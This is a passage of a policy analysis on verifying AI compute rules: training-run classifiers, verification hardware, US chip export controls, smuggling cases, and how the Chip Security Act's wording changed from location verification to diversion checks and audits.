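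Another weakness is that the classifier has not been systematically tested against disguised work, and Ansari notes that its accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across providers. A developer who knew which signals the classifier used could add filler calculations or break the run into short jobs, much as Volkswagen adjusted its engines to suit the test. These disguises would waste computing time, so a classifier might still increase the computing time needed to cheat, but nobody has measured by how much.

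Regulators could also attach their own equipment to existing machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure power use. An operator would declare what its chips had done, and a trusted set of machines would rerun samples of that work to check the declaration. The regulator would then compare all the declared work with the site's total computation, as estimated from the sensor readings. If the declared work made up only 70 percent of the total, the operator would have to account for the rest.

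According to the report, operators will probably be able to get around such equipment until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A national regulator that can compel testimony might learn more by questioning a few engineers than by using a classifier.

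### When checking an outcome requires hardware

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* examined which agreements between states can be verified. With existing hardware, states could verify that partners in a joint AI project were using pooled resources as agreed. They could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks, if they were willing to accept some risk of misuse. They could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute. According to the study, verifying such rules should become possible after five years of serious effort, but detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then.

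The study deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses. A government that regulates companies on its own territory has an easier job because it can demand records and enter buildings. The study's negative answer for today's data centers therefore applies mainly to treaties between rival states.

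Because one scheme that the study considers workable for data centers depends on special verification hardware, performance standards face a circular problem. A treaty could ban training runs above 10^26 operations and leave each state free to choose how to comply, but the states could not prove compliance to one another without particular equipment. Other outcomes do not have this problem, or have it only in part:

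| Outcome | How a regulator could check it | Is particular hardware necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Every exported chip is at its approved site today | An inspector counts serial numbers | No |
| Every chip stays there between inspections | Seals and cameras, or regular location signals | Some equipment, but operators have a choice |
| Model weights are safe from a criminal gang | Testers stage an attack | No |
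| AI jobs stop within 35 seconds | Testers send unannounced stop orders | No, if the logs are reliable |
| A cooperative company stays under a training limit | An auditor compares billing and power records | No |
| A rival state stays under a training limit | Trusted devices record or check the computation | Yes, for strong evidence |

Who has to prove compliance also matters. If an operator must prove that it met a standard, and only one device can supply the proof, the operator has to buy that device however it chooses to achieve the result. The standard is then an equipment mandate in practice.

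Governments can limit this problem by requiring only the measuring equipment. Since the 1990s, US acid rain rules have let power plants choose how to reduce sulfur dioxide but have required most of them to install monitors that measure their emissions continuously. A rule for AI data centers could require a sealed power meter or network tap and leave the operator free to choose its chips, software and security. Replacing a flawed meter would cost much less than replacing thousands of chips. But an operator that controlled the meter could falsify the readings, so an independent inspector would have to seal it and test it without warning.

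## What export controls have shown about each kind of rule

The United States has controlled exports of powerful computers since the Cold War. It has specified procedures, set limits and required buyers to make plans. The record is patchy because officials often had no way to check compliance, and in one important case they dropped a rule before it took effect.

### Guards for supercomputers and locks for machine tools

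In the 1980s and 1990s, a foreign buyer of an American supercomputer often had to accept a security safeguard plan. The Commerce Department chose the plan's conditions from a list that included round-the-clock security staff and daily inspection of usage logs. The staff could examine a program before it ran and suspend a job in progress. Applicants also had to identify anyone who would use the machine remotely, and each remote site might need its own addition to the plan. Most of these conditions specified a procedure, so they were closer to an equipment mandate than to a performance standard.

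India bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting on such terms in the late 1980s, after the US government refused to allow the sale of a more powerful model. India also started its own supercomputer program, which produced a working machine in 1991.

Safeguard plans were practical because each supercomputer cost millions of dollars, so guards added little to the price, and because there were few machines and few suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* lists a U.S.-Japan agreement among the international arrangements for controlling these machines.

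Officials chose which computers to control based on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Cheaper computers undermined this approach. Robert Johnston wrote in *The Nonproliferation Review* that buyers could reach supercomputer speeds by linking widely available processors, and that desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. In 1996 the government revised its controls and sorted countries into four tiers by risk.

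Congress then required the Commerce Department to check on high-performance computers after delivery to riskier countries. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says the department had completed 104 of these checks for exports in fiscal year 1998 and reported that all were favorable. But another 286 exports were still unchecked, nearly two-thirds of them to China. One unfinished check had found that two computers might have been diverted to a military user.

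The law set no deadline for the checks. GAO reported that the department also saw no point in trying to visit computers shipped to China before the two governments agreed on inspections. So the perfect score covered only about a quarter of the machines, and probably the easiest ones to visit. Any rule that relies on foreign inspections could have the same problem.

In 1998, GAO recommended that the government consider requiring physical changes to computers bound for higher-risk countries, so that buyers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted speed. According to GAO, the Commerce and Defense departments studied other options but never this one. Penalties were also modest. An IBM subsidiary that had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid $8.5 million, which GAO described as the maximum fine.

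Machine tools are the closest precedent for building a location control into a product. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers. The export paperwork described a simpler model. Several manufacturers, including DMG Mori, now fit relocation sensors to their machine tools. If somebody moves the machine, it locks until the maker confirms the new location and supplies a code.

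This lock detects movement instead of measuring distance, so it does not need an internet connection. It suits a machine that weighs several tons and stays in one place for years. Data center staff move servers for routine repairs, so a similar lock on AI chips would cause many more false alarms. There is little public evidence on how many diversions the machine tool locks have prevented, so they are better evidence that foreign customers will buy products with such locks than that the locks stop determined smugglers.

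### Chips built to fit under the limit

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license to send China any chip that had a processing speed of at least 4,800 on the scale now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip below either threshold did not need a license under this rule, so Nvidia designed two chips for China that calculated as fast as its best products but exchanged data more slowly.

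| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | License needed for China under the 2022 thresholds? | Under the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower links were less of a handicap than officials had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

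In October 2023, BIS dropped the rule's link-speed threshold and added one for performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. The revised rule covered Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP was about 1 percent below the new threshold of 2,400. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20 as well.

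Nvidia did this openly and broke no rule. The thresholds were easy to enforce, because a chip's speed can be measured before export and the designer had every reason to comply. But they were a poor proxy for the harm. BIS wanted to limit the AI systems that China could build, but chip makers treated the thresholds as design targets and made chips that stayed within them. This is the "teaching to the test" problem that Coglianese describes, and it arose even though the thresholds only defined which chips needed a license.

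### Approved data centers

BIS tried regulating the buyer as well as the chip. In September 2024 it announced that it would extend its Validated End User program to data centers. The program lets approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS said the extension aimed to protect national security through high standards of physical security and cybersecurity (*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 2024).

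Approval would follow a "thorough" review. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) explained that operators might have to give details of their customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to give the United States assurances about the technology.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the program much more specific. It created a universal approval, which let companies from the United States and 18 close partners build data centers in most of the world, and a national approval, which covered a single country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out the main limits. The security guidelines in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* drew on standards such as FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services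 that handle unclassified government data.

| Duty in the January 2025 rule | Type of rule |
|---|---|
| Keep no more than 25 percent of the company's AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them | Performance standard |
| For a US company, keep no more than 50 percent outside the United States | Performance standard |
| Have no ties to foreign military users | Performance standard |
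| Follow the controls in a named security standard | Equipment mandate, mostly of procedures |
| Have a credible plan to meet security standards and obey export law, or a record of doing so | Management-based rule |
| Tell BIS 180 days before chips go to a new site | Reporting duty |

A US company with a million identical chips could therefore have had up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of these could have been outside the partner countries, with at most 70,000 in any one non-partner country. These limits were clear and let the company decide where to build. But BIS could have checked them only with an accurate count of the company's chips at every site.

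The rule also capped the total computing power that most other countries could receive from 2025 to 2027. The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its allocation by giving the United States national security assurances.

None of these duties was ever tested in practice. Most were due to apply from May 15, 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. The most detailed security duties would have started in January 2026. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule "has never been enforced". Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that the repeal also ended the approval program for data centers.

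Gayed calls the old rule "central-planning overreach" and says it drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. He doesn't name any such deal in the newsletter, and the country caps never took effect, so any buyers who looked elsewhere were reacting to the proposal. The rule's cancellation shows that a complicated rule can take so long to phase in that a new government cancels it before it is fully in force. It isn't evidence that the rule's security standards were too strict or too lax.

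### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, BIS allowed case-by-case review of some chip sales that it had previously presumed it would refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names two of the chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the rule's limit of 21,000. The limit therefore seems designed to fit chips that already existed. Applicants have to make nine certifications, which combine several types of rule:

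| What the applicant certifies or provides | Type of rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' specifications are accurate and within the limits | Eligibility limit | An independent laboratory tests samples from every shipment |
| Total sales of the product to China and Macau are at most half of its US sales | Performance standard | The applicant's sales figures |
| The sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Performance standard | The applicant's supporting data |
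| The chips are not for military or weapons uses, and barred users will not have remote access | Performance standard | The applicant's confirmation |
| The buyer has procedures for screening its customers | Management-based rule | A description from the buyer |
| Remote users with links to China or seven other places are on a list | Reporting duty | Information from the buyer |
| A buyer that rents out chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission | Performance standard | The buyer's assurance |
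| The buyer has physical security | Management-based rule | A description of the measures |

The volume limit closes the loophole that produced the A800. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could send at most half that number, 200,000, to China. If it designed a chip only for China, it would have no US sales and so could export none. The rule also requires applicants to explain any change in a product's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell an altered version under an old name. The volume limit is a performance standard that regulators can check from sales records, but it limits only the number of chips, not how they are used.

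The laboratory test is the only requirement that involves examining the hardware, and it happens before the chips leave the country. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It measures processing speed, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity, and it can choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. These are good safeguards against false specifications, but they don't show where a chip is after export.

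After delivery, BIS depends mostly on what the buyer reports, and a buyer could describe excellent screening procedures and then not follow them. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China, just as they did in the 1990s.

BIS's paperwork estimate suggests that it did not expect these descriptions to be long. It predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too low for nine certifications with supporting data. If the estimate is right, the certifications will contain little for officials to check.

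The policy also varies oddly by destination. A Chinese company can get a case-by-case review to import an H200 directly from the United States to Beijing, but if it wants the chip for a data center in Malaysia, BIS applies a presumption of denial. Location alone would not explain the difference, since a US inspector would find it easier to visit the chip in Malaysia.

### A year of doubt about Chinese companies abroad

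Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even to their sites in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, as part of its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

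BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says the requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the May 2025 announcement created an opening, and that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported through it.

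Under the guidance, genuine data center operators did not, "until further notice", have to switch off chips they already had or stop servicing them. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), this includes data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

The requirement in this episode was an ordinary license condition based on where the buyer was headquartered, and the confusion came from BIS's own announcement. The episode therefore had nothing to do with the choice between equipment and outcomes. A location check would not have helped, because a chip in a Chinese company's Malaysian data center could be at the location listed in its paperwork. Researchers' smuggling totals for the same year will also differ depending on whether they count such chips.

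### Renting chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. BIS decided in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying cloud computing capacity, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The remote-access rule of November 19 narrows that position. Its main test is numerical, and requires a data center to have a license to supply 12 million TPP to Chinese and certain other customers.

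That is about 760 H100s. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, they would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU places extra duties on AI developers. The threshold therefore covers rentals much too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. But BIS is also concerned about customers who run advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

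The number is a performance standard for operators, since it limits the computing power they supply and they can decide how to stay below it. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share work as a unified whole. An operator that rented 600 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites would be over the limit, but two unrelated operators that each rented out 600 would not, even if they had the same customer.

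Whether a seller needs a license depends on its "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that a particular use is highly probable, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. The rule also imposes a management-based duty on data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A front company with well-forged ownership papers could still pass the investigation, and the seller might not have violated the rule.

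Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, do not need a license. To apply this exemption, operators must know what their customers are computing, which is much harder than knowing who they are. The same chips can recommend videos and later train a language model, so an operator would have to rely on a contract, or on usage data that a customer might be able to disguise.

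The rule addresses smuggling differently, by requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. Gayed says these reports are monthly and the first cycle began on December 1. The exemption is based on the assumption that American companies are less likely to lose chips or pass them on. That seems reasonable, but a shipment report doesn't show that the chips stayed where they arrived.

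BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system. This is a form of liability for governments, which have police and customs officers that chip companies lack. It could work on a country that depends on trade with the United States, but it could also punish honest local operators for smuggling they had no power to prevent.

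It is too early to judge the results. Data centers that were already supplying such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and the public can comment until January 19. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, some of which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable."

### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The higher figure Tavenner cites, over 450,000, covers both 2024 and 2025. Researchers have to work from news reports, court records, trade data and sellers' claims, all of which are incomplete. Smugglers hide their sales, and dealers may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers.

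In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to China in three months. If each chip cost $60,000 as part of a server, that would be about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same rate. The annual figure is below the CNAS middle estimate but within its range. It is also a minimum, because the newspaper could count only the deals it found.

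These estimates all indicate that diversion is a large-scale business, but they are too uncertain to show whether a particular rule reduced it. With a range this wide, researchers could not detect a drop in smuggling from 200,000 chips to 150,000 after a change in the law.

Criminal cases show more about how smugglers evade the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, workers in a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. That would fool a customs officer who relied on the label, but not a verifier who had the chip sign a challenge with its private key.

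A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme to supply China. They said the conspirators displayed thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors while the real ones went to China. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

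If the allegations are true, they show a serious weakness in inspections that only count machines. An auditor who checked labels at random could have reported that everything was in place. To catch the dummies, the auditor would have had to choose some servers, have them switched on and verify their chips' identities through attestation. Inspections and attestation therefore work better together, and the inspector needs only a laptop and a list of the chips' public keys.

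US officials have also used simpler hardware. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought smugglers might divert. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The trackers helped investigators build cases, but people in the trade knew about them, and some smugglers searched for them. A smuggler who finds a tracker can leave it behind. Trackers work best when few shipments have them and smugglers don't know which ones do, so they suit investigations better than a general rule.

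The number of prosecutions is a bad measure of smuggling because it depends partly on how many investigators there are. CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Extra staff could bring more cases even in a year when smuggling fell.

### A hardware rule that nobody has tried

No law or regulation has yet required AI chips to have a location feature. The pending Chip Security Act would require one, while Nvidia's tracking requirement is only a supplier's condition. The smuggling described above happened under license rules with few inspections, so it is evidence against those rules as BIS enforced them, but it doesn't show that mandatory location checks would have worked better.

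More inspectors might have caught many of the same smugglers. Supporters of hardware can answer that inspectors are slow and expensive, and that China might not let them in. But nobody has compared inspectors and hardware on similar buyers over the same period.

BIS could use the license requirement for the five high-risk countries to compare location signals with stock counts. It could require location signals for a random selection of licenses and quarterly stock counts for the rest. Inspectors would then make unannounced visits to a random sample of sites from both groups and have the chips switched on. If 5 percent of chips were missing from the sites with stock counts and 1 percent from those with signals, BIS would have good evidence that the signals deter smuggling. If the figures were about the same, the cheaper method would be the better choice.

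## The Chip Security Act and how its wording changed

The first version of the Chip Security Act would have required a location check on every advanced AI chip exported from the United States. Later versions would also accept an auditor's count of the chips at the data center. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, was introduced on May 8, 2025. A week later, Huizenga and seven other House members, four Republicans and four Democrats in all, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447.

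### The original duty

AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the House bill, gives the full wording. The bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require exporters to outfit each covered chip with a security mechanism that implements location verification. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, so the bill mandated equipment with a specific function but left the design open. It also limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so even this version could not have forced companies to use a technique that did not yet work.

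A second part of the bill gave Commerce one year to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload or change how a smuggled chip functions. Commerce then had two years to require any it judged appropriate.

### From location to diversion

The wording began to loosen within two months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, shows the edits. The original required exporters to outfit chips with a mechanism, while the draft required a mechanism that secures them. This small change allowed for audits, which can help secure a chip but can't be built into it. The draft listed audits, company certifications and timed replies to a landmark server as examples. It also doubled the first deadline to one year and removed the studies of workload checks and of changes to smuggled chips. But its main clause still called for location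 verification.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 dropped that phrase. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post critical of the bill, quotes the new clause, which calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally sent the chip to a destination of concern. In June, Huizenga offered a looser version as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

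| Clause | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A mechanism that implements location verification | A mechanism that enables reliable verification of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations go |
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting | Commerce "shall" make license holders report credible information about a moved, diverted or tampered chip | Commerce's rule must include a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce's rule "may" include that duty |
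| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then every year for three years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them | Commerce "may" require them |

If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the main duty would have taken effect by late June 2027 under the original deadlines, and any stronger mechanisms by the end of 2029. Under the newer deadlines, those dates would be the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. If AI accelerators last about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, many chips exported in 2027 would be near retirement by the time any stronger mechanisms took effect.

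The new wording also narrows what a license holder must report. Huizenga's amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Suppose an operator moves chips from Malaysia to Indonesia without permission. Under the original bill, a license holder that learned of the move would have had to report it, because the chips had left their licensed location. Under the committee's text, the license holder would not have to report the move if it could show that the chips were in Indonesia, unless Commerce had added Indonesia as a destination of concern. The move could still breach the export license.

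In another respect, the committee's reporting duty was stricter than the original. The May 2025 duty applied only to companies that obtained credible information, so a company that never looked would have had little to report. The March 2026 duty applied whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in permitted hands, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A chip that stopped responding without explanation would therefore have required a report. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether anyone has to report.

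### Who chooses the mechanism

Readers of the bill disagree about who would choose between audits and location signals. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location verification, states that exporters would have several options, with location verification probably the main one. Rehman believes Commerce would decide.

The text supports Rehman's reading. The main clause orders the Secretary to require a mechanism, and the definitions list acceptable mechanisms without giving companies a right to choose among them. Huizenga's amendment makes this clearer by requiring the Secretary to tell Congress within 210 days which mechanisms Commerce plans to propose. It also lets the Secretary set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so Commerce could accept audits in Japan but require timed checks in Malaysia.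 Commerce could also write a rule that lets exporters choose, however, which would make ASF and GeoComply right in practice.

Some options would suit only certain companies. Under the amendment, a company can vouch for its chips only if it keeps continuous and secure control of them, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia might qualify, but a chip maker that sold the same chips to a Malaysian neocloud probably would not.

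Politicians often describe the bill as if it still required a device. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office on the committee vote, says the bill makes chip manufacturers adopt "technical security measures". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). But Commerce could accept a visit from an auditor with a list of serial numbers, which is neither a tag nor a measure taken by the manufacturer.

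### 10,000 chips in Malaysia

Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 chips to a data center in Johor, the part of Malaysia nearest Singapore, and Commerce requires a timed check every day. A landmark server in Singapore accepts only replies that arrive within 5 milliseconds. A reply that fast must come from within 750 km of the server, so a chip in China could not pass the check.

Insiders then steal 200 chips and send them to China. If 0.1 percent of the chips miss a check each day for innocent reasons, the operator would see about 210 missed replies instead of the usual 10 or so, and would have good reason to investigate that day. A thief who took two chips a day would be harder to notice at first, but each stolen chip would stand out after missing a week of checks. The checks would not reveal where the chips had gone.

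If Commerce instead accepted an audit every three months, and the theft was equally likely on any day, the auditor would arrive 46 days after the theft on average and 91 days after it at worst. Whether the auditor notices the theft also depends on how many chips they examine. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one of the 200 missing chips, but if the thieves had taken only 50, the auditor would have about a 78 percent chance of noticing.

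Audits can catch some things that timed checks miss. If the operator moved 200 chips from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, the chips might still respond to the server in time, but an auditor in Johor would find them missing.

Rehman objects to the audit option mainly because the text calls only for "periodic" visits, which an operator could prepare for. The 200 chips would fit in 25 servers, which one or two trucks could carry back from Kuala Lumpur before an announced visit. Chips in China would be harder to return, but the operator could put dummy servers in their place, as prosecutors alleged happened in the Super Micro case.

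Attestation would expose the dummies only if the auditor disconnects each server from the network before challenging its chips. Otherwise a dummy could forward the challenge to the real chip in China and pass back a genuine signature, adding a fraction of a second that a person at a keyboard would not notice.

| What happens to 200 chips | Daily timed checks | Quarterly audits on announced dates | Quarterly audits on surprise dates |
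|---|---|---|---|
| They go to China for good | Missed replies within a day | A gap at the next visit, 46 days later on average | A gap at the next visit, 53 days later on average |
| They go to Kuala Lumpur and stay online | Probably no sign | No sign, if the operator brings them back in time | A gap at the next visit |
| They disappear before anyone switches them on | A sign only if the verifier has a list of expected chips | A gap at the next visit | A gap at the next visit |
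| A Chinese company rents them over the internet | No sign | No sign from a count | No sign from a count |

The audit columns assume that the auditor checks every chip's identity. Surprise visits take slightly longer on average because random dates leave some long gaps. An operator visited early in a quarter would also know that no visit was coming for the next few weeks, so a few extra visits would be worth their cost.

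The word "periodic" doesn't stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits. Huizenga's amendment also allows combinations of mechanisms. Daily timed checks with one or two surprise audits a year would be better for this site than either method alone, because the checks would reveal a large theft quickly and the audits would deter the operator from moving chips nearby.

### Whether the looser wording is a concession or a retreat

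The changes answer most of the industry's technical objections, since Commerce could now accept methods that need nothing new on the chip. Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it excludes chips in the United States. It also requires Commerce to propose how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill in March 2026, more than seven months after the House draft that listed audits.

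The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It doesn't estimate what the mechanisms would cost exporters. Exporters of these chips already need a license, and under the law that governs such estimates, new license conditions don't count as a mandate on business. For companies that need no license but would have to supply information, the office expected costs to stay below $214 million a year.

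Under the amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. The bill therefore does not order a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers as they are. To give chip makers firm protection, the bill would need to state that the Secretary may not require a kill switch.

The June amendment weakened the main duty by limiting it to what Commerce recommends, and those recommendations must be feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership. If Commerce recommended one announced audit a year, the law would require nothing more. Replacing "location verification" with "reliable verification" of diversion did not in itself weaken the duty, because a timed check that the operator can switch off might have satisfied the first phrase but not the second.

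The amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if the Secretary finds that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress must get 30 days' notice, up from seven in the July 2025 draft, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

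The Commerce Department could therefore use the June text to build a better system than the original bill required, but a reluctant department could do very little. Making the reporting duty compulsory again would reduce that risk. This would add little to the industry's burden, because the duty would apply to whichever mechanism Commerce had already chosen.

### A place in the defense bill

Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), a record of the session, lists the committee's March 2026 vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The Bloomberg article also said the Super Micro indictment the week before had given the bill new urgency. Huizenga presented the bill as supporting the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s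 Chip Security Act*. Rehman assumes, without giving evidence, that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines.

The Chip Security Act had unanimous support in committee, but such bills can still wait a long time for a vote of their own. Supporters have therefore tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* for the previous year's defense bill, but the Chip Security Act did not become law. Nvidia, with White House support, also lobbied that year to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act.

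In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the new defense bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

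Faisal describes the three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access to chips abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.
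- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad.

The first two concern what China may buy, and only the third would add a way to find out where chips have gone. But they affect one another. If Congress bans Blackwell sales to China, smuggled Blackwell chips will probably sell for more there, and weak verification will matter more.

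The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations to BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. A reward might lead a warehouse employee to report dummy servers that an auditor had accepted as real. This bill is not among the three measures Faisal lists.

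On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one negotiators needed, and that they could release the defense bill within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it. Faisal's description suggests that the choice between tracking and audits survived the negotiations. But negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so it was unclear whether the reporting duty would be worded with "shall" or "may".
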